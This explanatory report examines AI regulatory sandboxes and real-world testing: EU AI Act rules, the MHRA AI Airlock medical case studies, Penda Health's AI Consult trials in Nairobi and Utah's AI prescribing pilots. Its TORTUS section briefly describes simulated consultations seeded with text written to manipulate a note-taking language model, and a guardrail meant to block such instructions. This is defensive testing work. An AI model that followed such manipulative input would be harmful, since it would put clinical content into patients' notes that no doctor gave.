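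Officials often describe the purpose of sandboxes as "regulatory learning". Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists it as one of the German regulator's aims, alongside innovation and legal certainty, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that authorities' reports can recommend changes to the Act. The phrase covers knowledge about the rules, such as finding that companies misunderstand a definition in the Act, and knowledge about the AI systems, such as finding that a medical system misses tumours in patients with dense breast tissue. An authority could learn a lot about definitions without ever looking for missed tumours. CybeRights (2026) argues that sandboxes will deliver on their promise only if authorities deliberately design them for learning.

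Article 58 requires the European Commission to set common rules for national sandboxes, and the Commission published a draft in December 2025. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, if anonymous data would not be good enough and the system serves a substantial public interest such as health. Participants must keep the data isolated and delete it afterwards, and the work must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data they use. The article doesn't require those people's consent.

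### Testing outside a sandbox

A company that tests outside a sandbox runs the trial itself. Its plan must state where, on whom and for how long it will test, and how it will monitor the trial. If the national authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may begin, unless national law requires explicit permission. The FDA has the same 30-day limit for drug trials, but it has reviewed such plans for decades, while many of Europe's AI authorities are only now hiring staff. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies building that capacity as a considerable challenge.

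The Act sets no minimum or maximum number of participants. Suppose a company tests a hiring tool on 2,000 applicants and finds no serious failures. By the rule of three, the tool could still fail seriously for as many as 1 in 670 applicants, or 1,500 in a million.

The time limit means that tests can miss slow harms. A 12-month test, the longest that Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows, would have ended six months before rofecoxib's extra heart risk became apparent in the APPROVe trial. Article 76 lets authorities lift this limit inside a sandbox, so a sandbox would be a better place to study whether, say, doctors lose skills as they come to rely on AI. It also lets them waive the condition protecting participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. That is much harder to justify, although an authority can write its own safeguards into the sandbox plan.

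Under Article 60, people must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it, and some consequences can't be reversed. An employer can reconsider an application that software ranked too low, at least until the job is filled. But if software misses a cancer on a scan, correcting the result later doesn't undo the cancer's growth. A company can meet the condition by having a doctor read every scan as well, but then the test measures the doctor and the software together and shows little about how the software would perform alone.

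The company must report any serious incident and reduce the danger immediately. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The company must tell the authority how the test turned out, but Article 60 does not oblige it to tell anyone else. The public can see the test's entry in the EU register only if the company agrees.

### Consent and the police exception

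Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires organisers to obtain participants' freely given consent before a test begins. They must first explain clearly the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.

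These are strong rights, but people who leave can distort the results. Suppose a system treats 20 of 1,000 participants badly, and ten of those 20 leave and have their records deleted. The company then sees ten failures among 990 people and puts the failure rate at about 1% instead of 2%. It can avoid this by keeping an anonymous count of problems that occurred before people left.

Asking participants for consent also does not protect people outside the test. Suppose software ranks the job applicants who agreed to take part, while a manager reads the other applications. Both groups are competing for the same job, so an error in favour of a participant could mean that someone outside the test misses out on it.

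Law enforcement agencies can test an AI system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Police testing software that spots suspicious bank transfers, for example, could hardly ask money launderers for consent without alerting them. In such cases the EU AI Act requires that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people concerned, and that the organisers delete the personal data of those people afterwards.

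Under a strict reading, the police would breach the ban on negative effects if the software flagged an innocent transfer and detectives questioned the sender. The safest way to comply is to use shadow mode, but that cannot detect automation bias among the detectives, which may be the most dangerous failure. The people concerned are unlikely to complain, since they don't know about the test, so the authority has to make sure that the police keep to the conditions. Once the police have deleted the data, anyone who later discovers an error will struggle to work out whom it affected.

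### How far Europe has got

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also extended Article 60 to medical devices and other regulated products, and let member states use their own frameworks to permit tests of AI in products such as vehicles. The EU's AI Office may now run a sandbox too, mainly for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

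Few countries looked likely to meet the first deadline. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox in operation, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans.

Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on that experience. The guidelines should help companies across Europe, but a hospital or employer considering buying one of the 12 systems would benefit more from a list of the faults testers found and how often each occurred.

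Marcelin also warns that companies may choose whichever country has the least demanding sandbox. Joint sandboxes could reduce that problem, but financial regulators have found them hard to run. When an international network of regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, according to Allen.

Under the new timetable, the Act for now gives a company that wants to launch quickly little reason to hold a trial first. Article 60's rules on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems do not take effect until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that tests a hiring tool on real applicants needs an approved plan, the applicants' consent and a way to reverse the results, while a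 company that simply starts selling the tool does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. Protection from fines also matters less while fewer rules apply. Data protection and discrimination law apply either way.

### Are sandboxes a way to deregulate?

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes. According to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), the principles are meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, which appears to leave out the AI Act's own sandboxes. The proposal is for a recommendation, so it would not bind member states. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* says that sandboxes are not a form of deregulation, because they are temporary and safeguards remain in place, though they may include temporary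 exemptions from existing rules.

The charge fits some sandboxes much better than others. Under the AI Act, a company in a sandbox keeps its legal duties and is exempt only from fines. The FCA can waive some of its own rules for a test, but it cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. The SANDBOX Act, a bill US senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, goes much further. As introduced, it would let AI companies apply to have federal regulations waived or modified for two years at a time, up to a total of ten years. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage the risks. But companies release many generations of AI models in ten years, and a company's safety record with early models would be weak evidence that later ones are safe.

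Even a short exemption can become permanent if nobody has to justify extending it. Sarro found that Canadian regulators kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee crypto platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. A sandbox should have a stage gate, where a company that wants to keep its exemption must show from the trial results that customers were safe without the rule.

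## Britain's AI Airlock: eleven medical products under test

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical products. The MHRA has published detailed case studies, including how often some products went wrong, whereas the FCA's latest review lists no failures from its financial sandboxes. The case studies show how much a sandbox can reveal when no patient's care depends on the product.

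The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 developers applied and the agency chose five. Each had to have its own data and a product ready to test. One became insolvent and the other four finished. Seven of 51 applicants took part in the second phase, which the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes.

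The Airlock has three settings. In simulations, regulators, doctors, engineers and others hold a workshop to discuss how to handle a product in a given scenario. In virtual tests, developers run the product on stored or synthetic data. In the real-world setting, they run it where people would use it, such as in a hospital, but keep it separate from decisions about patients.

| Product | Task | Main tests |
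|---|---|---|
| **Pilot** | | |
| AutoImpression | Summarises radiology reports | Synthetic reports |
| SmartGuideline | Answers doctors' questions from guidelines | Question sets and a session with trainee GPs |
| OncoFlow | Prepares cancer cases for treatment meetings | Anonymised records and a survey of clinicians |
| FAMOS | Monitors other AI products | X-ray readers at two hospitals |
| **Phase 2** | | |
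| TORTUS | Drafts notes of consultations | Simulated and real consultations |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital stays | Synthetic notes |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses bowel cancer slides | Comparison of two versions |
| Nu | Coaches people who are losing weight | Workshop only |
| Octopath | Finds and counts cells on cancer slides | Workshop only |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | Workshop only |
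| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Workshop only |

A workshop can show where experts disagree about the rules, but not how often the product fails, because nobody is using it on real cases.

### Tests that could not affect patients

The real-world setting is a kind of shadow mode. A patient whose anonymised X-ray goes through the system runs no medical risk from the AI, so the argument for asking her consent rests on privacy rather than safety. But researchers can't learn whether the product leads to better or worse treatment. Doctors may also check an AI system's answer more carefully, or less, when a patient is waiting for it.

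TORTUS was a special case because doctors were already using it with patients. The experiment ran in the background and didn't change anyone's notes, but AI was also drafting notes for the patients whose consultations the experiment used. At the Octopath workshop, patient representatives said that people would expect to be told when AI had helped to analyse their results. Patients would presumably expect the same when AI writes their medical notes.

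### SmartGuideline: no hallucinations in 436 answers

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline retrieves relevant passages from national treatment guidelines and a drug reference book, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Reviewers checked 436 of its answers for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that the source does not support. They found none, compared with 23 in 436 answers from the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

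By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could still be as high as 1 in 145. At that rate, a doctor asking it ten questions a day would get a hallucination about once every 15 working days. The test questions also came from the same guidelines and drug book that SmartGuideline searches, but doctors have questions that no guideline answers.

The baseline's 23 hallucinations varied in seriousness. The reviewers counted seven factual errors, eight wrong guideline sources and 12 cases of correct information that did not match the source, with some answers in more than one group. The system compared with the baseline made no factual errors.

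In its risk assessment, AutoMedica gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest possible score for both likelihood and severity because none had occurred. The likelihood score is defensible, but the severity score is not, because a test without hallucinations cannot show how much harm one would do.

In 413 tests, an earlier version also produced no hallucinations, but it failed to answer 35 of the questions (8.5%). The later version failed to answer five of 436. Some of these failures depended on how the question was worded. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". AutoMedica reasoned that a missing answer carries no clinical risk, which is true only if the doctor then looks up the answer elsewhere.

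### FAMOS: trainees, night shifts and rising agreement

FAMOS, made by Newton's Tree, is a dashboard for monitoring AI that a hospital has bought from other companies. It tracks the quality of the input data, the AI's outputs and how often staff agree with them. In the pilot, four people in Glasgow and four in Leeds read chest X-rays with suggestions from commercial AI systems. Over time, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable.

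The Glasgow readers may have been developing automation bias, but their agreement with the AI would also have risen if they had learned that it was usually right. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong and whether readers accepted more of them over time.

The hospitals are also hard to compare because their readers differed in experience and working hours. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and their sessions included night shifts and early mornings. Leeds had one trainee and three radiographers with more than ten years' experience, all working between nine and five. Inexperience, tiredness or some other feature of the Glasgow hospitals could explain the trend, and these data can't separate them. With so few readers, one unusually trusting person could also have produced it. A better study would have put trainees and experienced readers on both day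 and night shifts at both sites.

These were interim results, and the case study says only that they "may suggest" a susceptibility to automation bias. But the executive summary of the same MHRA report says the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" and names fatigue and inexperience among the causes. The evidence supports only the case study's more cautious wording. Still, the dashboard detected a change in people's behaviour that testing only the AI's accuracy would have missed.

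### TORTUS: why the virtual and real results differed

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail checks any extra text the doctor types and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis. The Shell compares the draft with the transcript and the doctor's text, and removes or rewrites statements that neither supports.

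The company, TORTUS AI, wanted to know how often the product went beyond taking notes to influencing medical decisions. It counted a note as out of scope if it contained at least one unsupported statement that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A language model, GPT-5.2, made that judgement. In one example, the note recorded advice the doctor had not given, which was to seek help if symptoms got worse. A high rate therefore doesn't mean TORTUS was regularly diagnosing patients.

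The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives these shares of notes with out-of-scope content:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The separate programme report states that the rate fell from about 39% to 20% "with guardrails active", but also that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use. These findings are compatible because the table shows that the 20% is the rate with both safeguards on, and that The Shell, which brought the rate down to 17% by itself, was responsible for the improvement.

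The drop from 39% to 30% with the Context Guardrail alone is still unexplained. TORTUS AI's significance test used a different measure, the share of passages in each note that were out of scope, which fell only from 2.9% to 2.8%. The 30% may also be a misprint. For a yes-or-no measure, the percentage determines the standard deviation, and the standard deviation published beside the 30% matches a rate of about 40%, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

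The Context Guardrail did better in the simulation because every simulated consultation included text that testers had written to mislead the system. Real doctors seldom try to manipulate their own note-taking software. They typed extra text in only 15% of consultations, so the guardrail had nothing to check in the other 85%. It may still stop rare, serious misuse, but the study of real consultations was too small to show whether it would. Only 87 consultations included typed text, and even if none of those contained an attempt at manipulation, the true rate among consultations with typed text could be as high as 3%.

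The Shell, by contrast, worked well in both settings. Hallucinations come from the language model, which was part of the simulation, but manipulation depends on what users do, which the testers had to guess. This is only one product, but it gives developers a reason to trust virtual tests more for finding faults in the software than for finding problems in how people use it.

These rates also depend on an AI judge. In the earlier pilot, Philips tested an AI judge on summaries of radiology reports, and it gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. Two radiologists who checked the same summaries objected, for example, to recommendations for surgery, which a radiologist would not usually make.

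TORTUS AI's *Hardening The Shell* describes a much larger test of The Shell, run in the background on more than 150,000 real consultations whose notes contained hallucinations. The Shell removed 92.7% of the 193,410 hallucinations that the company's software had detected. The same software approves the corrections, so any kind of error it can't recognise would be missing from both counts. The company doesn't store the notes, which protects patients' privacy but means that researchers can't go back and look for a new kind of error if somebody later suspects one.

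### Human checks weaken as trust grows

Doctors must review each TORTUS note before it enters the patient's record. With both safeguards on, the transcript or the doctor's own text supported an average of 98.9% of the passages in a real note. Workshop participants pointed out that people may check less carefully when a product is this reliable. The MHRA concluded that companies should not assume that human oversight will stay equally effective throughout a product's life.

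Improving the software can then make patients' records worse. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month and doctors catch 80 of them, so 20 reach the records. An update halves the errors to 50, but doctors have come to trust the system and now catch only 20 of them, so 30 reach the records. If the hospital judges the system by how many corrections doctors make, it will see a fall from 80 to 20 and conclude that the update was a great success.

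Participants suggested monitoring how long doctors spend on each note and how much of it they change. Both measures are ambiguous, because a doctor may spend less time and edit less when the notes are better or when she has stopped reading them properly. A hospital could find out which by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many of the errors doctors catch. It would have to repeat the test over months, since trust takes time to build. NHS England's team, which developed Safe Summarisation, also concluded that measuring over-reliance requires long-term data from real use.

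Some companies want to reduce human checks. DeepX Health used its workshop to explore whether a plan agreed in advance with regulators could lower, in stages, the number of its AI's outputs that doctors confirm. Even if the software stayed the same, the risk to patients could rise because fewer people would be able to stop a mistake.

### How good is the Airlock at finding failures?

Many of the Airlock's findings concern the rules. Phase 2 ended with 31 recommendations, largely about guidance, evidence and monitoring. The MHRA helped to design the virtual and real-world tests in that phase, but the companies carried them all out and analysed the results themselves. In the pilot, the agency's staff did not see the test data or review the products' technical files. That was reasonable for a programme set up to explore regulation rather than approve products.

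The programme also left open how bad a result must be before somebody acts, and a stage gate needs such a threshold. Newton's Tree had not settled what level of human-AI agreement should prompt an investigation. TORTUS AI did not set a rate of out-of-scope notes at which its product should move to a stricter regulatory class.

Even a clear threshold can mislead if it applies only to an average. The Octopath workshop considered a cancer-detection model that met a 90% target for sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds. Its performance varied noticeably from week to week, so a good annual figure would overstate how well it worked for patients whose samples arrived in a bad week.

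Testing in phase 2 also lasted only about five months, while technical experts involved in the programme thought six to 12 months would be more appropriate. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated phase 2, found that participants valued the open discussions but wanted them to produce clearer guidance.

Realistic use did reveal things that the developers could not have learned from simulations. TORTUS AI found that doctors seldom type anything into the box that its guardrail protects, and that the quality of notes varied much more in real consultations than in simulated ones. Obtaining these findings did not make patients less safe, and the company can use them to decide where to direct its efforts.

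In a virtual test, NHS England's team added an invented disease to synthetic patient notes halfway through a four-week period to see whether its monitoring would register the change. The monitoring did not register it. The team thought the summariser might have coped by using context to work out the meaning, which would be harmless. But it noted that neither the summariser nor the AI judge had information about the disease, so both could have missed the same errors, which would be dangerous in an epidemic of a new illness. The metrics registered a change only after the team deleted the symptoms and other supporting details from the notes.

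The Airlock's findings feed into a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). The rules for note-taking software have already changed. During the tests, TORTUS was in the lowest-risk class of medical device, for which companies certify their own products. By June 2026 it was operating in the next class up, with an external audit. In August, TORTUS AI's chief executive wrote that the MHRA had deregulated some products of this kind and left NHS buyers to check them. He recommended that buyers look for products in the higher class, which includes his own. Buyers who choose a deregulated product will have to set their own limit on out-of-scope notes.

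## Nairobi clinics: from shadow mode to a randomised comparison

Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, use an assistant called AI Consult while the patient is in the room. It uses a language model to read their notes and point out possible mistakes, so it can affect decisions about patients, which the Airlock mostly kept AI away from. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

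### Two safety reviews of the first version

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024, and clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases. One had too little information to judge, and the team found no harmful advice in the other 99. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that this audit helped give Penda's managers the confidence to go further.

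*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less reassuring review. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. Clinicians had followed this advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 cases, although they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits reviewed. Follow-up checks found no patient who had been harmed.

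The difference between the reviews is too large to be chance. If 7.8% of answers contained harmful advice, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Penda's team gave each answer a single mark from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), so a long answer with four good suggestions and one dangerous one could still have earned a 4. The later panel answered a separate question about harm. It also looked only at the tool's longest type of answer, which had more room for mistakes.

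### Shadow mode as a control group

The second version, from January 2025, automatically checks the record whenever a clinician finishes a section, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell signals optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on the alerts for a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, which showed how often clinicians without the tool would have received each alert. Developers more often use shadow mode as a stage before live use. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found that 21% of 8,532 registered medical AI trials were silent evaluations of this kind.

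That comparison showed that the alerts were achieving very little at first. Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one section was still red at its final check. Initially, this was 35 to 40% among clinicians who could see the alerts and about the same among those who couldn't.

The silent alerts also raise an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the shadow group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see, and Penda's reviewers thought that following them might have prevented the death. Withholding the alerts was defensible because nobody knew in advance whether they would do more good than harm. But an organisation running shadow mode could have a doctor immediately review a short list of the most serious alerts, though this would make the comparison slightly less reliable.

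### What live use exposed

The first difficulty was excessive alerts. In testing before launch, acknowledging one red pop-up could make the tool check the next section before it was finished and show another pop-up. The tool also issued red alerts for patient history details that Penda's clinicians did not normally record. Engineers corrected both faults, but after launch clinicians still reported being prompted for tests that their clinics didn't offer. Penda kept adjusting the thresholds during the first month, which it called the induction period.

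Staff discovered the second difficulty only by sitting with clinicians at work. Advice arrived too late because the system slowed as more people used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a similar failure in Thailand, where an eye-disease system that had been as accurate as specialists on stored images failed because of poor lighting and slow internet connections.

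Clinicians also failed to follow good advice. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when a warning about the prescription was hard to act on. From March, Penda coached them to write notes during the visit, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That share fell to about 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

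Ranking clinicians this way is risky because it rewards them for following the software's advice even when it is wrong. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended with a green one. For alerts about diagnostic tests, however, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour, so pressing clinicians to clear those alerts was unlikely to help patients. A better ranking would also give credit for rejecting bad advice.

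### How independent physicians rated the records

To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

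| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits in the main period and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that these very high rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the apparent benefit.

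When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Because they did not know which group a visit came from, random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one, but it does make the absolute error rates less trustworthy.

A more serious concern is that the physicians rated notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. By the end, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would improve the record without improving the patient's care. The largest gain was in history-taking, where the rating depends most on what the clinician writes. Prescriptions are less susceptible to this problem, and the physicians also saw fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group.

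Two OpenAI models also graded the records and found larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. This is weak support, because an OpenAI model had given the advice and related models may share its biases. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### Improving a tool while testing it

Penda was right to fix the tool during the rollout, and leaving the alerts unreliable to keep the experiment consistent would have been indefensible. In the induction month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen.

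The changes nevertheless make the results harder to interpret. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and incentives for the larger effect in the main period, but by then the software was also faster, its instructions had changed and clinicians had had a month's practice. The evidence that the effect on treatment grew at all is only suggestive. Going by the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

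Only clinicians with AI Consult received the coaching, so the 13% reduction is the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Coaching clinicians to write notes during the visit might have reduced errors without any AI. Penda could have separated the two effects by giving the shadow group the same coaching on notes. A clinic that uses the software without the coaching might not get the same result.

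### Did patients do better?

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Patients' later behaviour can also be a misleading measure. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that measured success by return visits might therefore reward overprescribing.

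Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm. The AI group had 20,589 visits, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of such harm is about 1 in 6,900 visits if staff reported every case, or 1 in 690 if they reported a tenth of them.

A separate randomised trial then used patients' health as its main outcome (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms persisted or the clinician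 had missed a diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. Adjustment was reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

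The same six physicians reviewed 2,000 records and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. They also rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and clinicians followed only 195 of the 1,000 in full. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced its effect. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may still have been applying what they had learned from AI Consult.

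The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team considered extending the trial to measure serious harms such as deaths and hospital stays, but decided that recruiting enough patients was impractical.

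### How quality improvement changed consent

Penda treated its first rollout as quality improvement, meaning a change to its own service rather than an experiment on patients. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study and required no new consent. It reasoned that patients would have received the same care in the rollout anyway, and that the researchers used only routine data with names removed. Penda had already offered patients a general consent form that covers research on such data and follow-up calls.

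The researchers left out the 22% of eligible visits in which patients had not agreed to the form, which covered only the use of their data. Whether AI checked a patient's care depended on which clinician the patient saw. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study. None did, which may mean that they were content or that few knew they could.

In the later trial, research assistants told patients about the AI tool and obtained written consent before the consultation. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients refused, so asking for consent was feasible. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

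Asking for consent slowed the trial down. At the trial's pace, enrolling 139,000 patients would take more than three years, compared with about nine months at the pace of the quality improvement study. The faster method would still need a better way to follow up with patients than telephone calls, which most of them don't answer.

### Drug-style phases for clinical AI

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) adapts the phases of drug testing to systems like this. Phase 0 covers users' needs and accuracy on stored data. In phase 1, where drug researchers would look for a safe dose, developers set thresholds and check that people understand the output. In phase 2, they test the system with its intended users in a medical setting and look for over-reliance. Phase 3 is a large trial that measures the effect on patients' health, and phase 4 monitors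 the system after adoption. The four-phase plan from Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues also moves from safety to efficacy, and then to effectiveness compared with an existing standard.

Park and colleagues insist that phase 3 should compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than pit clinicians against the AI. Penda's experience supports this, since good alerts had almost no effect until clinicians could see them in time and had reason to act.

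The phases were much less orderly in practice. Penda was still setting alert thresholds, a phase 1 task, during an induction month in which clinicians used the tool in 8,201 of the visits studied. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their scheme, noting that researchers may have to repeat several phases at once when a system learns or its data change.

### Trials of systems that keep changing

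*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues that language models are poorly suited to trials that freeze the model, because developers can update them from new data, users change how they work with them, and hospitals will soon run many models that affect one another. The Nairobi trial used a fixed version of GPT-4o, and its results appeared 11 months after enrolment ended.

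Under their remedy, "dynamic deployment", developers treat the model, its users and the software around it as one system, which they keep updating and measuring during the trial. They cite adaptive drug trials as a precedent, in which results from earlier patients influence how researchers assign later patients to treatments. But the drug stays the same in those trials, so the trials are not a precedent for combining results from different versions of an AI system.

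Fast feedback can also train a system towards the wrong goal. Deaths are too rare to guide monthly updates, so developers would have to rely on measures such as unresolved alerts or return visits. At Penda, relying on return visits could have favoured unnecessary medicines. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves think continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots and systems with no human supervision.

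A more cautious approach allows updates but requires each one to pass a test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for changes that developers choose using an AI judge's scores. Independent reviewers would compare the new and old versions on cases the developers had never used, without knowing which version produced which answer. The team would decide in advance what counts as passing and which results would make it restore the old version. Broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse would also need a test in real care.

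Under these rules, engineers at Penda could have sped up the alerts after a quick check, but a new threshold for chest pain would have had to pass the blind comparison. Replacing GPT-4o would affect every patient, so it would justify a new randomised comparison in the clinics.

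## Utah: AI prescriptions with supervision withdrawn in stages

Two pilots in Utah are meant to lead to AI systems that prescribe without waiting for a doctor, whereas in the Nairobi clinics a clinician made the final decision about every patient. Two companies run the pilots. Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in January 2026, and Nolla Health began using it to issue new prescriptions for acne in October. Doctors check every prescription at first and fewer as each pilot goes on.

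### How Utah sets rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements". These resemble the sandboxes in Britain and the EU, except that each company signs its own contract, which relaxes particular rules for one product. The office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant an agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

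Utah law generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an agreement with the state. That agreement is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

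The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The 12 months began when the parties signed, so more than two had passed before any patient could use the service. The state avoided this problem in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla's parent company, which starts the 12 months when customers can use the AI.

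### How Doctronic handles a renewal

A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of records of dispensed medicines. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can ask a Doctronic doctor about it.

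The list of about 190 medicines includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as blood thinners.

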